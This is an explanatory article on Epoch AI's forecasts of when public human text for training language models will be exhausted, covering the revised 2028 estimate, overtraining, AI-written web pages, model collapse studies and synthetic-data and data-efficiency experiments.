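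Villalobos and Ho also cautioned that the scaling laws might be wrong, as earlier ones had been, and that there might be a way to scale with less data. In a footnote, they gave the example that Hoffmann and colleagues had lowered the recommended increase in data for ten times the compute from fivefold to threefold. But the fivefold increase in the older advice was for model size, so the correction actually raised the demand for data.

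The 20% is an informal number from a poll of some Epoch staff. The team combined the answers with a geometric mean, which gives low answers more influence than an ordinary average does. If one person answered 5% and another 80%, the geometric mean would be 20%, while the ordinary average would be about 43%. The team did not publish the individual answers, so readers cannot tell how much the staff disagreed.

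The dates were repeated more widely than the team's estimate of a 20% chance of a slowdown. In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* reprinted the table and warned that developers could use up high-quality text by 2024, but did not mention that estimate. The prediction made headlines that week, Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, but Sevilla told Quach that Epoch was already revising it.

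## Why was the forecast moved, and how has it held up?

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues published a rewritten *Will we run out of data?* for the machine-learning conference ICML. The new median forecast was that text would run out in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They now thought much more text was usable, because work in 2023 had found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections of books and papers, and that a model can be trained on the same text several times with little harm. The 2022 forecast had been about right on when datasets would reach 9 trillion words, but wrong that high-quality text would run out at that point.

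### A larger stock

The team based the new estimate on the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives

$$250\times10^{9}\times\frac{7000}{4}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}$$

or 440 trillion tokens. A simulation over the full range of each input gave 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 to 1,200 billion.

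Most of this text is not worth training on. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues filtered Common Crawl into a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on it outperformed those trained on curated collections. Marion and colleagues used part of the same archive and got their best results by keeping only about a tenth of the original text. Based on this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated web. At 20%, that is about 100 trillion tokens.

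Villalobos and colleagues then allowed for training on the same text more than once. A model learns less from a second pass over a text than from new text, and in 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted a scaling law that converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of new ones. Under that law, repetition could stretch a dataset by an estimated factor of 3 to 15 at most. Reaching 15 would take far more than the usual one to four passes, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

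To project demand, they gave equal weight to an extension of the historical trend, now 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and a projection from compute. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so the historical trend alone needs

$$\frac{\log_{10}(300/10)}{0.38}\approx 3.9\text{ years}$$

to reach the effective stock, which is where the 2028 date comes from. Growth of the web hardly matters. The team put it at 0% to 10% a year, while datasets were growing by 140%.

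This comparison is mismatched, though, because the historical trend counts each token in a dataset once, while the effective stock includes the benefit of training on tokens more than once. A developer at the limit would have about 100 trillion unique tokens and would train on them several times. On the same trend, datasets reach 100 trillion unique tokens in about 2.6 years, around the start of 2027. Repetition accounts for the remaining year or so before 2028.

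### Why four years later?

Epoch AI attributes the forecast's move from 2024 to 2028 to two findings that led it to raise its estimate of the text available for training. Dropping the 2022 assumption of a fixed mix of web text and curated sources made the estimate about 5 times larger. Allowing for models to train on the same text several times multiplied it by another 2 to 5.

Together, these changes make the stock 10 to 25 times larger, or 1 to 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM). At a growth rate of 0.38 OOM a year, the larger stock lasts 2.6 to 3.7 years longer, which is close to the actual revision. At the growth rate from the September 2022 analysis, it would have lasted five to seven years longer, so the higher estimate of demand offset much of the gain in supply.

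### Overtraining brings the date forward

The compute projection assumes that developers train compute-optimally, with 20 tokens per parameter. If they use k times as many tokens per parameter, the compute formula becomes

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20\,k\,C}{6}}$$

so for the same compute C, the model needs √k times as much data. Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes about 2.2 times the data, and overtraining by 100 takes 10 times the data. At 0.38 OOM a year, these bring the date forward by 0.9 and 2.6 years. Epoch AI's own projections give 2027 and 2025.

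Villalobos and colleagues thought overtraining by a factor of 5 was reasonable. In their simple model of a developer's costs and revenues, overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could maximize profit. Meta had overtrained Llama 3-8B by nearly that much, but the larger Llama 3-70B by only about 10. Overtraining a model near the frontier of compute is expensive, so the 2025 date depended on developers overtraining their largest models as heavily as their small ones. No developer disclosed a dataset close to 300 trillion unique tokens in 2025.

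Developers could also make models larger without adding data. Epoch AI estimated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could give the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. Models could therefore keep improving after the exhaustion date.

### The 2022 forecast in hindsight

The 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text was 9 trillion words. DBRX's training dataset reached that size in March 2024, and Llama 3's passed it a month later with about 11 trillion. The 2024 date was remarkably good as a forecast of dataset size.

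The forecast has held up partly by luck, because its published date was earlier than the paper's stated inputs imply, but the largest datasets also grew faster than the paper assumed.

The forecast of scarcity failed. Datasets kept growing, and by April 2025 Qwen3's had about 27 trillion words, well above the top of the 2022 interval for the stock of high-quality text (17 trillion, or about 19 trillion after allowing for growth). The 2022 definition of quality seems to have been too narrow, since Penedo and colleagues had found that filtered web text worked better than the curated sources. Their finding counts against the other explanation, that developers ran out of good text and made do with worse.

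It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to Qwen3 a year later, the largest disclosed dataset grew from 15 to 36 trillion tokens, a factor of 2.4, which matches the projected rate. Another 20 months at that rate would bring it to about 150 trillion by December 2026, more than the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens left after filtering. Nobody has disclosed a dataset of that size. Either growth has slowed or the companies with the largest datasets are not disclosing them, and public information is not enough to tell which.

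### Epoch AI's later reports

Later in 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion. Training on all of it would allow about 30 times more data and 30 times more parameters, and so 900 times more compute. At fourfold annual growth, compute would increase that much in about five years.

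Epoch AI expected images and video to extend the limit. It estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that a model could encode an image or a second of video in about 22 tokens. That adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. After allowing for filtering, repeated passes and other uncertainties, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens would be available by 2030.

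A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, which is more than the low end of that range but less than the high end. Epoch AI still expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips. The video estimate is also very uncertain. The ICML paper's figure of 1,350 trillion tokens, at about 30 tokens a second, implies 45 trillion seconds of video, over four times the later estimate.

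Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, keeps the forecast for text. On current trends, a frontier training run could use all public human text before 2030, and sooner with heavy overtraining. But Epoch AI expected developers to have enough data overall, because they could turn to images, video and synthetic data.

Much of the case depends on reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens this way from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data. Compute can then keep growing while the amount of human text grows much more slowly. The method works best where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI was unsure how far the benefits would extend to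 other tasks.

### Peak data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known case for scarcity at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying that "we have but one internet" and comparing its text to fossil fuel. He expected pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text, to end in its current form. He still expected AI to progress, and suggested agents and synthetic data as the next step. His position is closer to Epoch AI's than the phrase "peak data" suggests.

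Restricted access is one reason the usable stock of text could be smaller than estimated. Epoch AI doubted that copyright would remove much text overall, since individual authors rarely sue and large publishers can sell licenses, as The Atlantic and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. But it thought restrictions would disproportionately affect some of the best text, such as books and reputable news.

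AI-written text is also spreading across the web. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. In 2026 samples, around 10% of pages on .com sites showed these signs, compared with only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

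The 35% figure is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and they are not a random sample of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably in error. That share is small compared with 10%, but about as large as the whole result for universities and government.

These pages have had little effect on the exhaustion date so far. If developers threw out a tenth of all web text, the stock would shrink by 0.05 orders of magnitude, which would bring the date forward by about six weeks. The greater worry is that developers will fail to filter these pages out, and that training on them will make the next models worse.

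### Does synthetic text ruin models?

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this worry to a wide audience with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). Model collapse is their name for what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. Rare events disappear first, because a model underrepresents them in its output and its successor then trains on even fewer. In one experiment from an earlier version of the work, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and its successors on model output. The successors' error on real text rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

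Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained a series of small language models on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The error kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that, for a simple linear model, the error grows without limit if data is replaced. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed bound if data accumulates. Their largest language model had only 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

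Synthetic data can do harm even when the real data is kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Kazdan and colleagues that a model can end up worse than one trained only on real data if too much synthetic data accumulates. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

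Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. Two groups had disagreed about whether the same chart, in which error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues considered the catastrophic versions avoidable under realistic conditions, but took the loss of rare data seriously. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation paper, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of it.

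A larger experiment at Meta suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters a lot. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of model-written text: rephrased web pages and "textbooks" written from scratch. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster, and textbooks on their own were clearly worse. Mixtures with textbooks, but not rephrased text, showed some of the patterns that model-collapse theory predicts.

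The speedup probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the comparison was with unfiltered Common Crawl, and rewriting messy text in clear English has some of the same benefits as filtering it well. The experiment also covers only one generation of synthetic data, so it can't show what happens after many.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford restricted the supply of web text, which Kang and colleagues did not do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), they limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how good a model they could train with unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the model worse, because it began to memorize its training text. This contradicts the form of the Muennighoff scaling law used to calculate the effective stock, in which more passes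 always help. Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and left out most runs where it occurred.

The Stanford team reduced the memorization by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one, and the best models then trained for 8 to 16 passes over the data. The team also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Together, these changes matched the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. The standard approach already included repeated passes, so this gain comes on top of ordinary reuse.

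If it held for frontier models, a factor of 5.17 would postpone the exhaustion date by just under two years, at a growth rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. But it compares the limits the two approaches would reach with infinitely many parameters and, for the new approach, infinitely many models. The team estimated those limits by extrapolating from actual runs. A more practical result is that a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

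In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) then added synthetic text to the same 200-million-token setup. Rephrasing every document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real data, and more rephrasing seemed unlikely to help much. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them raised that figure to 1.80. On the same trend, that equals about eight months of growth.

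The text generator, Llama 3.1 8B, had already been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge outside the dataset. The team gave reasons to think this doesn't explain all of the gain, but a developer that has already used all the available text would have no outside source to draw on.

The newest of these experiments shows how much compute such savings can take. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million tokens, a dataset 360,000 times smaller than Qwen3's. The team found that an earlier recipe for training on repeated data gave worse results beyond about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and adding ensembles lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 with the same compute, and to just below 3.20 with ten times as much.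 The full drop is a 14% reduction in perplexity, a measure of how many next tokens the model is in effect choosing between.
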